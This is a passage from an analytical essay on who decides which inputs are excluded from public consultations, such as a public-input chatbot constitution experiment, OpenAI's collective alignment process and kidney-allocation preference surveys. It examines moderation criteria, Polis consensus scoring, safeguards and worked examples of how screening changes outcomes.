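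Another option is a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for how abusive it seems. A classifier that relies too heavily on particular words could reject the statements that most clearly oppose abuse, even though a moderator can see at once that they aren't hateful. For example, participants in the chatbot experiment voted on rules against racism, torture, slavery and self-harm, and one accepted statement mentioned paedophilia to condemn it.

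If hateful statements are rare, even an accurate classifier could flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 20 of the 1,127 statements were hateful, and a classifier caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 hateful statements and about 55 harmless ones, so if organisers removed everything it flagged, about three quarters of what they removed would be legitimate. They could instead have a person review the 73 flagged statements, which would take a little over an hour at a minute each. The two hateful statements it missed would still go to a vote unless somebody noticed them.

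Software could also keep the record that the chatbot experiment lacks, by requiring a reason for each rejection, whoever made the decision, and storing it beside the statement. Organisers could then publish how many statements were rejected under each criterion, and readers could check whether the reasons fitted the statements.

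## Who decides what is excluded, and by what authority

Anyone who controls which statements the public may vote on has power that does not show up in the votes. In the early 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who studied power only through the outcomes of contested decisions. They argued that people also have power if they can confine decisions to "safe" issues and keep threatening ones from coming up. They called this nondecision-making. In a public consultation, this power belongs to the gatekeepers, meaning any person, body or program that can exclude an input before aggregation.

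*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the idea of nondecisions does not separate matters that somebody covertly kept off the agenda from those kept off by a general bias. The same distinction is useful here. When a moderator rejects a statement, critics can ask the moderator why and challenge the decision. In the Duke kidney survey, contribution to society dropped out because few respondents thought of it. Nobody had to decide against it in particular, but the researchers did choose the rule that removed it, so critics have to challenge that rule.

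Different grounds for exclusion also require different knowledge. An engineer can tell whether a chatbot is able to phone the police, but engineering knowledge gives no special insight into whether a criminal record should affect someone's chance of getting a kidney transplant. We should therefore not expect any one gatekeeper to have the best claim to decide every kind of exclusion.

### Designers and organisers

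Organisers have a practical claim to decide what is excluded, because they know what the exercise is for. Someone also has to remove submissions that are just random letters so that other people can vote on sensible ones.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel thinks that people who disagree about principles for AI may still accept the outcome of a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. Huang and colleagues cite him and present the method of their chatbot experiment as one possible approach to such a process, because every participant could express views and vote on equal terms. That is a fair description of the voting but not of the moderation, since they write in Anthropic's post that the Collective Intelligence Project "unilaterally moderated" the statements by criteria that it and Anthropic had chosen beforehand.

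Letting a partner, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), moderate "unilaterally" had some merit. Anthropic sells chatbots, so it had a commercial interest in the rules, and this arrangement kept it from deleting the public's proposals itself. The protection was only partial, because Anthropic had helped to choose the criteria and shared in the selection and editing after the vote. CIP also had an interest. It called public input into model behaviour "crucial" when it announced the experiment, and an organisation that promotes public input has some reason to want the public to look sensible. Nothing in the published examples suggests that this affected its decisions, but a second moderator with no stake in the experiment would have made that easier to rule out.

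The Duke researchers could claim that the public supplied the features and that they only sorted and cut them, which gives their list more authority than one they had invented. But they explain the cut to three features by a drop in the counts, and a cutoff that depends on the counts can favour one result even if nobody intends it. They could have avoided suspicion of this by deciding before the survey how many features they had room for.

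### A public vote on what may count

In a policy memo about the chatbot experiment, Huang and colleagues complain that a few developers mostly set the values of AI systems and that the public has little chance to weigh in. Anyone who accepts that complaint should also worry about a few organisers setting the limits of a public vote. The obvious remedy is to let the public vote on the limits first.

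Somebody still has to frame that vote. If participants may propose their own criteria for exclusion, an organiser has to moderate the proposals, and a further vote on how to moderate them would need framing too. An organiser must eventually decide without a vote, but a prior vote is still worthwhile because outsiders can check how an organiser worded seven criteria far more easily than how a moderator handled 1,127 statements.

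The voting rule matters more than the wording. Suppose 100 people vote on whether disability should count against a patient. Of the 90 voters without a disability, 80 say yes. Of the ten disabled voters, one says yes. A simple majority rule would admit the feature with 81% support, against the wishes of nearly everyone it would harm. A rule requiring a majority in each group would exclude it, because only 10% of disabled voters approve.

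If a feature needs support from every group, any group can block one that counts against it. Heavy drinkers could exclude drinking from a kidney survey, even where it predicts that a transplant will fail. Their objection might produce the same tallies as the disabled voters' objection, so organisers need an argument about equal standing to treat the disabled voters' objection as decisive and the drinkers' as one consideration among others. No vote can supply that argument. A prior vote is better suited to features such as having dependants, where people disagree without denying anyone's standing. Organisers should also say beforehand what will happen to a feature that doesn't get the required support, since keeping it and dropping it are both decisions.

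### Health professionals, the community and patients

Experts claim authority because they know what a rule will do, but their preferences may differ from the public's. Sypek, Howell and colleagues (2021) measured this difference in Australia in *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation*. In March 2018 they recruited 1,237 members of the public, of whom 1,082 finished the survey. Between October 2018 and January 2019 they surveyed 206 professionals who worked in organ donation or kidney transplantation, nearly half of them doctors.

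The researchers used best-worst scaling, in which respondents pick the most and least important items from a series of short lists. Members of the public completed ten lists of allocation principles, and professionals completed fifteen. A statistical model combined each group's choices into scores for 29 principles, from 0 for the group's bottom principle to 100 for its top one. The table shows every principle that reached the top six in either group.

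| Principle | Community score | Professional score |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for those waiting longest | 100.0 | 81.4 |
| Priority for patients who are difficult to transplant | 94.5 | 81.7 |
| Equal access for men and women | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Priority for the sickest | 93.9 | 44.1 |
| Maximise quality of life | 93.2 | 85.2 |
| Equal access whatever a patient's socioeconomic position | 91.9 | 82.7 |
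| Maximise survival | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| Minimise waiting time | 81.6 | 89.9 |
| Equal access for Indigenous people | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| Best kidneys to patients with the best predicted survival | 74.9 | 100.0 |
| Best kidneys to the young | 71.1 | 90.1 |

Five of the community's top six principles concern equity, while five of the professionals' top six concern getting the most benefit from the available kidneys. Only quality of life appears in both sets.

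Suppose each group could design a survey limited to its six favourite principles. The community's survey would describe how ill each patient was and how long they had waited, but not their sex or wealth. The professionals' survey would describe age and predicted survival. Respondents to the professionals' survey could not show concern for the sickest patients, so the resulting weights would not reflect that concern.

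Limiting the list to six principles exaggerates the disagreement between the community and professionals. Three of the community's equity principles rank seventh, eighth and ninth among professionals, only a few points below the cutoff, so a list of nine would include them. It would still leave out priority for the sickest, which professionals ranked 20th out of 29. Sypek and colleagues add that a low score does not mean that respondents opposed a principle, since they were only ranking the principles against each other.

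Some of the gap probably reflects differences in knowledge rather than values. About 70% of the community respondents said they knew little or nothing about transplants. They gave a high score to maximising survival, where the benefit is explicit, but a lower score to matching the best kidneys with the patients likely to live longest, which is one way to achieve it. An expert could reasonably say that these respondents supported the goal but didn't recognise a way to achieve it. That argument is weaker for priority to the sickest, which is easy to understand without medical training.

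Community respondents also disagreed with one another. A further analysis divided them into three groups. About 29% mostly cared about treating people equitably. The largest group, 42%, wanted to help the worst off. The remaining 30% favoured patient survival and the young, which puts them closer to the professionals. A gatekeeper who consulted the community through one or two representatives could easily miss an entire group.

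Australia's kidney policy arrangements had this problem. Sypek and colleagues report that one or two community members sat on an advisory committee with up to 22 health professionals, and they think this places too heavy a burden on the community members. Some survey respondents did not want that burden and wrote that doctors should decide.

Patients also have a claim to a say, because they bear the consequences of the rules. Only 48 of the 1,082 community respondents were on dialysis or had received a transplant, and Sypek and colleagues call for separate research on their views. Patients' interests also conflict. Someone who has spent eight years on dialysis gains if priority goes to those who have waited longest, while a newly diagnosed 25-year-old gains if it goes to the young. So a patient panel would need members in different situations, and even then it should not make the final decision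 about which patients come first.

Neither the public nor professionals can be relied on to exclude judgments of social worth. In written comments, some members of the public wanted lower priority for people who had criminal histories, used illegal drugs or had tattoos. One professional wanted to give priority to getting "workers back to work", and another to single parents. These views come from a minority who chose to comment, but because some comments contradicted ethical guidelines, Sypek and colleagues conclude that consulting people does not replace ethical critique.

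### Chain of Alignment, which divides the work

If experts know more about means and the public has the better claim to choose ends, each group could decide what to exclude within its own area. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) proposes this division for language models. In its example, Alice judges a chatbot's replies to someone in a medical emergency. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may prefer the more dangerous reply. A survey that records only her preferred reply can't separate her aim from her mistaken prediction about which reply would achieve it. Konya and colleagues therefore ask the public to approve objectives and experts to write rules that will achieve them.

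They tried this with about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts, for three kinds of conversation about mental health. The objectives went through four steps:

1. About 300 members of the public discussed what they wanted, and the language model GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with broad agreement.
2. The experts revised the objectives in a two-hour workshop.
3. Another 300 or so members of the public voted on the revised versions.
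4. The researchers kept each objective that had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive segment of the population.

The last requirement uses a measure called max-min bridging. If *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of segment *i* that supports objective *j*, the bridging score is

$$\alpha_j = \min_i a_{ij}$$

Group-aware consensus, the measure in the chatbot experiment, multiplies the levels of agreement in groups that software finds in the votes. Max-min bridging takes the lowest level of agreement among segments that the researchers define, such as age, religion and political party. Max-min bridging can protect a small religious minority whose members are scattered among larger opinion groups. If their religion is one of the segments and all of them vote against a statement, the statement's bridging score is zero. This protection depends on who chooses the segments.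 Also, with about 300 voters, a small minority might have only two or three members in the sample.

The final objectives had 96% to 98% support overall, compared with 76% for a complete policy on mental health that an earlier version of the process had produced. Konya and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily about objectives than about policies. Another explanation is that objectives are vaguer. Nearly everyone can support keeping a user safe, but they may disagree about when the chatbot should override what the user wants.

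Experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. If *i<sub>rj</sub>* is the share of experts who thought that rule *r* would make objective *j* more likely, and *d<sub>rj</sub>* the share who thought it would make it less likely, the rule's score for that objective is

$$\phi_{rj} = i_{rj} - d_{rj}$$

Averaging over the objectives gives the rule an overall score between −1 and 1. The actual rules scored from 0.13 to 0.65, with an average of 0.35.

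The average hides choices about values. If every expert expects a rule to help 12 of 20 objectives, harm four and leave four unaffected, the rule scores (12 − 4)/20, or 0.40. That is above average, even though the rule harms four things the public had voted for. Whether the gains justify the harm is a moral question, which the researchers settled by using a formula that weights all objectives equally. They could have weighted the objectives by the public's ranking or asked people to vote on such conflicts directly.

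A language model graded 65 chatbot replies against the finished rules, and its scores correlated closely with the experts' judgments of whether the replies served the objectives (*r* = 0.84). This is good evidence that the rules captured what the experts thought, but it doesn't show whether the public would have agreed.

The roles were also less separate than the proposal suggests, because both GPT-4 and the experts handled the objectives before the public voted on them. If either had dropped an aim that people cared about, the high support for the remaining objectives would not have revealed it. The researchers could let the public restore discarded objectives, or put the original and expert versions of an objective to the same vote.

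### Laws and official bodies

Legislators and official bodies can exclude a feature before any researcher writes a survey. They have a public mandate that organisers lack, and their exclusions apply to everyone who does the same job.

American transplant policy excludes some considerations by federal regulation. The regulation, known as the Final Rule, requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgment and to seek the best use of donated organs. It also forbids basing them on where a candidate lives or is listed, except to the extent that other requirements, such as avoiding wasted organs, make this necessary. A national policy of putting nearby patients first would therefore need a medical or practical justification, even if it were popular. The transplant network's statement of ethical principles names utility, justice and respect for persons, and rules out considering a patient's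 social worth.

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for self-driving cars. One rule prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age or sex, when an accident is unavoidable, though the commission did allow general programming to reduce the number of people injured. The rules were only advice, but in 2021 the German parliament wrote a similar ban into the law on autonomous driving. A self-driving car in Germany is therefore not allowed to use age to choose between victims, although age was the feature that most people named in the Duke study. There may be good reasons to treat transplants and crashes differently, since age can predict how much a patient will benefit from a transplant but has no such connection with a crash.

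Official exclusions can also affect what a survey can find. Sypek and colleagues worded one of their 29 principles to fit Australia's national ethical guidelines. The principle was that access to transplants should be equal whether or not a patient's past lifestyle had contributed to the disease. The community gave it a score of 25.5 and professionals 42.4. Someone who wanted to penalise smokers could express this only by rating equality as unimportant, but someone who cared more about waiting time could give the same rating. Sypek and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite wording, giving priority to patients whose lifestyle had not contributed, might have received a different score. Researchers can follow a guideline when they build the allocation system and still ask the public about it in neutral words.

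Official bodies also make mistakes. The American transplant network, for example, allowed kidney-function formulas with a race term until 2022. A law or guideline is a strong reason to keep a feature out of the final system, but it should not stop anyone from measuring what the public or patients think of that feature, because without such evidence it is harder to argue for changing the rule.

### Developers after the vote

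A developer can still set the result aside, since it controls the training of its model. It also has grounds to do so, because it is responsible for what the model does and may know of risks that participants never considered. But it has a financial stake in the decision.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes such a process. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to comment on behaviour covered by its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants did not read the document. They each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their rankings. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, three of which it designed to cover different realistic opinions. Participants could therefore rank only the responses OpenAI gave them, although they could also describe what they wanted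 in their own words.

A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read the participants' responses and wrote proposals, and separately, a model found patterns of disagreement and tested which changes would reduce them. The model missed some subtleties. For example, the researcher had inferred that participants wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the model did not pick this up.

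OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility", which is roughly the distinction between inadmissible and out of scope. OpenAI also warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the document's order of authority.

According to LLMBase's news report *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences. By OpenAI's account, it hesitated over the political content because its reviewers considered whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, whereas participants had judged one conversation at a time. Participants had also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that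 users would become emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

These are good reasons not to treat the rankings as a verdict on policy, but weaker reasons to leave the public out of the next step, because OpenAI could have explained the risks to the same participants and asked again. It concedes that it did not check its final proposals with them, so they never had a chance to correct its interpretation. OpenAI has since continued this work. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria, so outsiders can inspect why a crowd preferred one response to another. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Better feedback makes it easier to spot when OpenAI rejects public input without justification, but does not prevent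 OpenAI from doing so.

Anthropic has used little of the public's constitution. At the time of the chatbot experiment, Claude relied on a constitution put together by Anthropic employees, and the public's version went into a separate research model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, and its announcement mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote. Anthropic had presented the project as an experiment and did not have to adopt all 75 of the public's principles, but it would be wrong to describe Claude as governed by rules the public chose.

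### Safeguards, and which of them the projects used

Because each gatekeeper has a weakness, it matters whether other people can check the exclusions. The table compares five safeguards across three projects.

| Safeguard | Duke kidney study | Chatbot experiment | OpenAI's Model Spec process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria published in advance | None reported, and the cutoff depended on the counts | Set in advance, published with the results | Only the general grounds of principle and feasibility |
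| Reasons for each removal | General rules only | A few examples | Given for two main areas |
| Several independent reviewers | Two people sorted the answers | Described for merging statements, not for moderation | Internal review |
| Appeal | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Disclosure of rejected items | Counts for five dropped categories, but not for race | Data from before and after processing | Participants' responses, and the two main areas of refusal |

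Setting criteria in advance prevents a moderator from inventing a reason to remove an unwelcome answer. Publishing them before people take part is better still, because participants can object or adjust what they write. Neither helps much if the wording is loose. A moderator can stretch "irrelevant" to cover almost anything, so the criteria should include examples of statements that would pass and statements that would fail.

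Readers can spot that kind of stretching in a log that gives a reason for every removal. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges, who give reasons that later judges can use as precedents. Moderators could work the same way. If one moderator rejects a rule on criminal records as out of scope, the next to see a similar rule should either reject it too or explain why it is different.

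The chatbot organisers had more than one person split and merge statements independently, but they describe no such check on moderation, which removed far more statements. A second moderator would have needed about 19 hours to review all 1,127 statements at a minute each.

Raw agreement between two moderators would be hard to interpret. If each rejected 76% of statements at random, they would still agree on 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. With *p<sub>o</sub>* as the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* as the agreement expected by chance,

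$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two moderators who agreed on 85% of the statements would have a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They could then discuss the statements on which they disagreed. They could still share a prejudice, so it would help to choose moderators with different politics.

Disclosure lets people outside the project do some of this checking later, but it cannot help the participants if it comes after the developer has trained the model.

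None of the three projects reports an appeals process, the only one of these safeguards that gives the excluded person a part in the decision. In a simple version, organisers could tell each author which criterion the statement failed and allow one attempt to reword it. A small panel of participants, chosen by lot, could settle the remaining disputes. If one in ten of the 852 rejections in the chatbot experiment had led to an appeal, the panel would have had about 85 statements to consider. Organisers would have to hear appeals while voting was still open, then show the restored statements more often so that they could collect enough votes.

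## How much screening determines the final result

The number of statements a moderator rejects is a poor measure of how much screening affects the outcome, because one rejection can change it and hundreds may not. In the chatbot experiment, moderators rejected 852 of 1,127 statements, but it is unclear from that total how many would otherwise have become rules. Finding out requires comparing the actual result with the one the same people would have produced under a different screen.

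### The same people and the same rule, with a different screen

The test changes only one thing. The participants, their opinions and the aggregation rule stay as they were, while the list of permitted features or statements is different. Let *S* be the set of inputs that the organisers admitted, *e* an input they excluded, and *R*(*S*) the final result of aggregating *S*. Excluding *e* was decisive if

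$$R(S) \neq R(S \cup \{e\})$$

Screening will often leave the final result unchanged, because people would have voted the excluded input down anyway. When screening does change the result, the excluded input might have won a place itself, or its presence might have changed how other inputs fared. The second effect is easy to overlook because it can occur even when the excluded input would have lost.

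How much screening matters also depends on what we count as the result. Leaving a feature out of a kidney survey might change the weights without changing who gets a kidney, and leaving out a statement might change a chatbot's list of principles without changing any of its answers.

Testing exclusions one at a time can miss some of their effect. If two participants submit the same popular idea in different words, the idea is lost only when both statements are removed, so testing each removal separately shows no effect. Researchers should therefore also test exclusions in groups, for example by restoring everything that moderators rejected as out of scope.

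The test measures how much a screen affected the result, not whether the screen was justified. If including race would have changed who received kidneys, that is a strong reason for having left it out.

### What the kidney simulations measured

Freedman and colleagues tested the public's weights in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Each simulated day, some patient-donor pairs arrived, others left, and a program looked for swaps. Half of the matches then failed, to imitate the last-minute problems of real transplants. The researchers ran 20 five-year simulations, both with the weights and with the standard program, which treats all patients alike.

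This comparison works as a test of screening, although the researchers did not intend it as one. The standard program shows what would have happened if they had excluded all three of age, drinking and general health. It matched about 62% of pairs, whatever the patient's profile. With the weights, the program still matched about 62% overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Excluding all three features would therefore have greatly changed who got a kidney while barely changing how many people did.

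The difference mostly affected patients who were hard to match. A patient with type O blood can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB blood can give one only to a type AB patient. Pairs with either problem have few chances of a swap. In a second set of 20 simulations, the weights made the favoured patients in these pairs much more likely to be matched and the others less likely. The program matched all other pairs at about the same high rate with or without weights. The choice of features therefore matters much more to a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood than to one who is easy to match.

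The researchers also tested whether the sizes of the weights mattered. The fitted scores drop steeply, from 1.000 for the top profile to 0.236 for the second and 0.003 for the last. When the researchers replaced these with evenly spaced scores in the same order, from 1.000 and 0.999 down to 0.993, the program matched each profile in very similar proportions as before.

The result could have been different, because the program adds up the scores of everyone who would receive a kidney. Suppose it must choose between treating the first- and last-ranked patients and treating the second- and third-ranked patients. With the original scores, the first pair has the higher total, 1.003 to 0.340. With the evenly spaced scores, the second pair does, 1.997 to 1.993. Conflicts like this must have been too rare in the simulations to have much effect.

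If the order of the profiles mostly determines the final result, the list of features may matter more than the exact weights, because adding or removing a feature can change the order. This is an inference, since Freedman and colleagues never ran the simulations with a different list.

### Adding dependants or leaving out age

Their survey data allow a rough estimate of the result a different list would have produced. Besides scoring each profile directly, the researchers fitted a model in which every feature has its own multiplier. In this model, for example, a 70-year-old's score is a fixed fraction of the score of an otherwise identical 30-year-old.

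The published scores from this model appear to be misprinted. The table's rows run from the most popular profile to the least, but the scores in this column seem to follow the order of the profiles' identification numbers.

| Profile number | Patient | Score as printed | Score in number order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.132 | 0.291 |
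| 2 | 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Multiplication shows that the scores are correct in number order, not as printed. A 30-year-old with both a past cancer and a drinking habit should score 0.291 × 0.132, or 0.038. That matches the score in number order, but the printed score is 0.089. The other combinations also fit in number order, and so do the respondents' choices, which put the patient with a past cancer ahead of the heavy drinker. The error does not affect the simulations, because they used the direct scores.

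The corrected multipliers are 0.089 for being 70, 0.132 for drinking heavily and 0.291 for a past skin cancer. Take a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who rarely drinks, both otherwise healthy. The model predicts that a respondent will choose the younger patient with probability

$$\frac{0.132}{0.132 + 0.089} \approx 0.60$$

Now suppose the survey had also described dependants, that only the older patient has any, and that having them doubles a patient's score. The probability becomes

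$$\frac{0.132}{0.132 + 2 \times 0.089} \approx 0.43$$

The doubling is an invented figure, and it would mean that two thirds of respondents favoured the patient with dependants when everything else was equal. Any multiplier above about 1.48 would be enough to put the older patient ahead, and 1.48 corresponds to about 60% of respondents favouring the patient with dependants.

A program that has one kidney and two possible recipients will always pick the one with the higher score, so a fall from 60% to 43% is enough to reverse its choice. Leaving out dependants would therefore give the kidney to the younger drinker in every case of this kind.

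Such cases may be uncommon. We can estimate how often a different list would change a choice by assuming that the eight profiles are equally common, that half the patients with each profile have dependants, and that the program repeatedly chooses between two patients drawn at random.

| Change to the survey | Choices reversed | Ties broken or created | Total affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the sizes of the scores but not their order | 0% | 0% | 0% |
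| Add dependants, with a multiplier of 2 | 1.6% | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Leave out age | 15.6% | 12.5% | 28.1% |

Adding dependants would reverse only one kind of choice, between a younger drinker and an older patient who rarely drinks and has the same cancer history. It would mostly break ties between patients of the same age, habits and health. Leaving out age would matter much more. The chance that respondents would choose the younger drinker over the older patient would fall from 60% to 12%, and many other comparisons would also reverse.

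These percentages are based on the assumption that the remaining multipliers would stay the same whatever else the survey described. That is doubtful, because respondents guess at what a description leaves out. The percentages also concern a choice between two patients for one kidney, whereas a real exchange compares whole sets of swaps.

The calculation shows that a feature with a tiny weight can still be decisive, because any preference breaks a tie. So a few prejudiced respondents would be enough to make race decide between otherwise identical patients.

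### Statements that would have won or lost anyway

We know how people voted on some statements in the chatbot experiment. The statement against training AI on diversity, equity and inclusion principles lost its vote, so it would not have made the list whether or not moderators had removed it. The same is true of the proposals that AI should have emotion or be an ordained minister.

Screening most clearly changed the final result by removing the requests that the AI cite its sources and speak all languages. Both scored well above the cutoff, but the organisers left them out after the vote.

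We cannot say the same of the rule about reporting illegal activity, because no vote on it has been reported. Many people might have liked it. Slightly fewer than half of the accepted statements scored above the cutoff, which gives a rough idea of the odds. If the statements that moderators removed as out of scope were about as popular, nearly half of those removals could have changed the final result. If there were 40 such removals, almost 20 ideas would be missing. The actual number is unknown, and many of the removed statements may have been duplicates or unpopular.

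The organisers had also limited the list to 95 distinct ideas. If they had readmitted a popular statement and it had taken one of those places, the lowest-ranked idea would have dropped out. Screening out a popular statement can therefore put an unrelated proposal on the list.

Changing the list may have little effect on the chatbot, or an effect nobody wanted. Training the chatbot on the rule about illegal activity might only have taught it to claim that it would contact the police. But a rule to cite sources could have changed many answers, whether or not the sources were real.

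### How removing one statement affects the others

Polis scores a statement by multiplying the levels of agreement in different opinion groups, and the groups depend on the votes on every statement. Removing one statement can therefore change the scores of the others. In the chatbot experiment, the software sorted people into two groups, one of 708 and one of 386.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Voters fall into groups of 60% and 40%, mainly because they disagree about individual rights and the common good. On a separate statement about privacy, the estimated agreement is 0.98 in the larger group and 0.70 in the smaller one. Its consensus score is

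$$0.98 \times 0.70 = 0.686$$

which is below the cutoff of 0.723. Moderators then remove the statements about individual rights and the common good. The software has to divide people by something else, such as how friendly they want the chatbot to be, and this has nothing to do with their views on privacy. Each new group therefore agrees with the privacy statement at the overall rate:

$$0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.868$$

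The score rises to 0.868², or about 0.753, and the statement passes. Nobody changed a vote on privacy, and moderators never touched that statement.

The rise happens partly because a disagreement between groups disappears and partly because the smaller group loses its extra influence. Under the original grouping, the less enthusiastic 40% of voters counted as much as the other 60%.

Removals can also lower a statement's score. If the software divided the same voters into three groups instead of two, and each group agreed at a rate of 0.868, the statement would score only 0.654. It would fail even though every group supported it equally.

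In the real experiment, the cutoff would probably have moved too, because Huang and colleagues set it from the ranking. If removals had raised every score equally, the same ideas would have qualified. A regrouping matters when it raises some statements' scores more than others. The statement that the AI should know and respect all religions scored 0.722, so a small relative gain would have moved it past the statements just above it.

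Screening also affects how many votes each statement gets. The experiment's 38,252 votes averaged 139 for each of the 275 accepted statements. Spread over all 1,127 submissions, they would have averaged 34. With few votes, even a very popular statement can miss the cutoff, because Polis starts every group's estimate at one half. If four people in each of two groups vote on a statement and all eight agree, its score is (5/6)², or 0.694, and it fails. With five in each group, its score is (6/7)², or 0.735, and it passes.

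An unscreened vote is therefore a poor baseline. Hundreds of duplicates and lines of nonsense would have taken votes from sensible proposals, some of which might have failed as a result.

### What the trained models can show

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the data, the prompts, the number of training steps and the random seeds. They then compared the models on several tests.

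| Test | Model trained on the public's constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, on knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| GSM8K, on school mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as an Elo score from human ratings | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as an Elo score from human ratings | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

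The two models were about equally capable. An Elo score summarises how often raters prefer one model to another, and on the usual scale a gap of 22 points means they preferred the Anthropic version about 53% of the time. The paper describes the gap in harmlessness as only just statistically significant, while Huang and colleagues report no significant difference in Anthropic's earlier post.

The main difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the information given can't settle a question. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, a difference the researchers call "clear but small" in their post. It also showed less bias than Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic product of the same size, in six of the nine, but that comparison is less controlled because the product had extra features.

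Bias fell especially far for disability, which the researchers suggest may be due to the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. The accessibility principle draws partly on a statement that moderators could have rejected as a request about the product. If the researchers' explanation is right, the model might have been more biased if the moderators had applied their criteria more strictly. No one has tested this by training a model without the principle.

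There is better evidence that one principle can affect an answer. The public's list includes a preference for the "least scary" response, which Anthropic's list lacks. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined and the other model began telling one. The researchers had chosen prompts to bring out such differences, so the example does not show how often a single principle matters.

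On political questions, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American opinion across the spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The public's emphasis on impartiality may have led it to do so.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of screening. The two lists differ in who wrote them, what they cover, how long they are and how they are worded, as well as in what moderators removed. To measure the effect of moderation, the researchers would have needed to train another model on a list from the same public, screened differently, and they did not. We can't tell from the lower bias whether moderation helped, hurt or made no difference.

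Even with a third model, the training method might have hidden the effect. The researchers used the same prompts for both constitutions, which they call "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any prompt. If they had restored a rule about citing sources but few prompts called for sources, the model would have had little chance to learn it.

### Experiments that changed the options

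Political scientists and economists have more direct evidence about the power to control a list of options. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine describe a flying club choosing which aircraft to offer its members. Preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the club would choose among these by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine were both members, had preferences about the outcome, and had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, in some circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not know how wide that range of circumstances was.

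A simple case shows how this can happen. Ninety members must choose between fleets A, B and C:

- 30 members prefer A to B and B to C.
- 30 prefer B to C and C to A.
- 30 prefer C to A and A to B.

A beats B by 60 votes to 30, B beats C by 60 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 30. If the club first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B and C makes A the winner, and starting with A and C makes B the winner.

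Someone who can remove a fleet before the meeting has the same power. The club chooses A if C is removed, B if A is removed, and C if B is removed. If the first vote would have been between A and B, removing A changes the winner from C to B, even though A would have lost to C in the final vote.

Members can partly resist by voting strategically. In the first agenda, those who like A best can see that A would lose to C in the final vote. If they support B from the start, B beats A and then C, which gives them their second choice instead of their last. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* says that, in the usual theory, an agenda setter has almost dictatorial influence when everyone votes sincerely and much less when everyone votes strategically. It argues that this theory considers too few kinds of agenda, and that the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters, when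 the full range allowed by parliamentary practice is included.

In a Polis vote, by contrast, participants judge each statement separately, so a statement cannot lose because of which alternative it was paired with. We therefore cannot use the committee results to estimate how many Polis statements depend on moderation. However, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) says that the agenda clearly has power when committee members can barely talk to one another, and that it was still unknown how far this power extends beyond such conditions. The chatbot participants were in a similar position because they could not discuss the statements with each other, so they had no way to organise support for an idea that moderators had removed.

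Researchers can also leave out a possible answer. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, collected 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma asked which of two people or groups the car should spare, with no option to treat them equally. The results suggested that people wanted cars to spare women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor.

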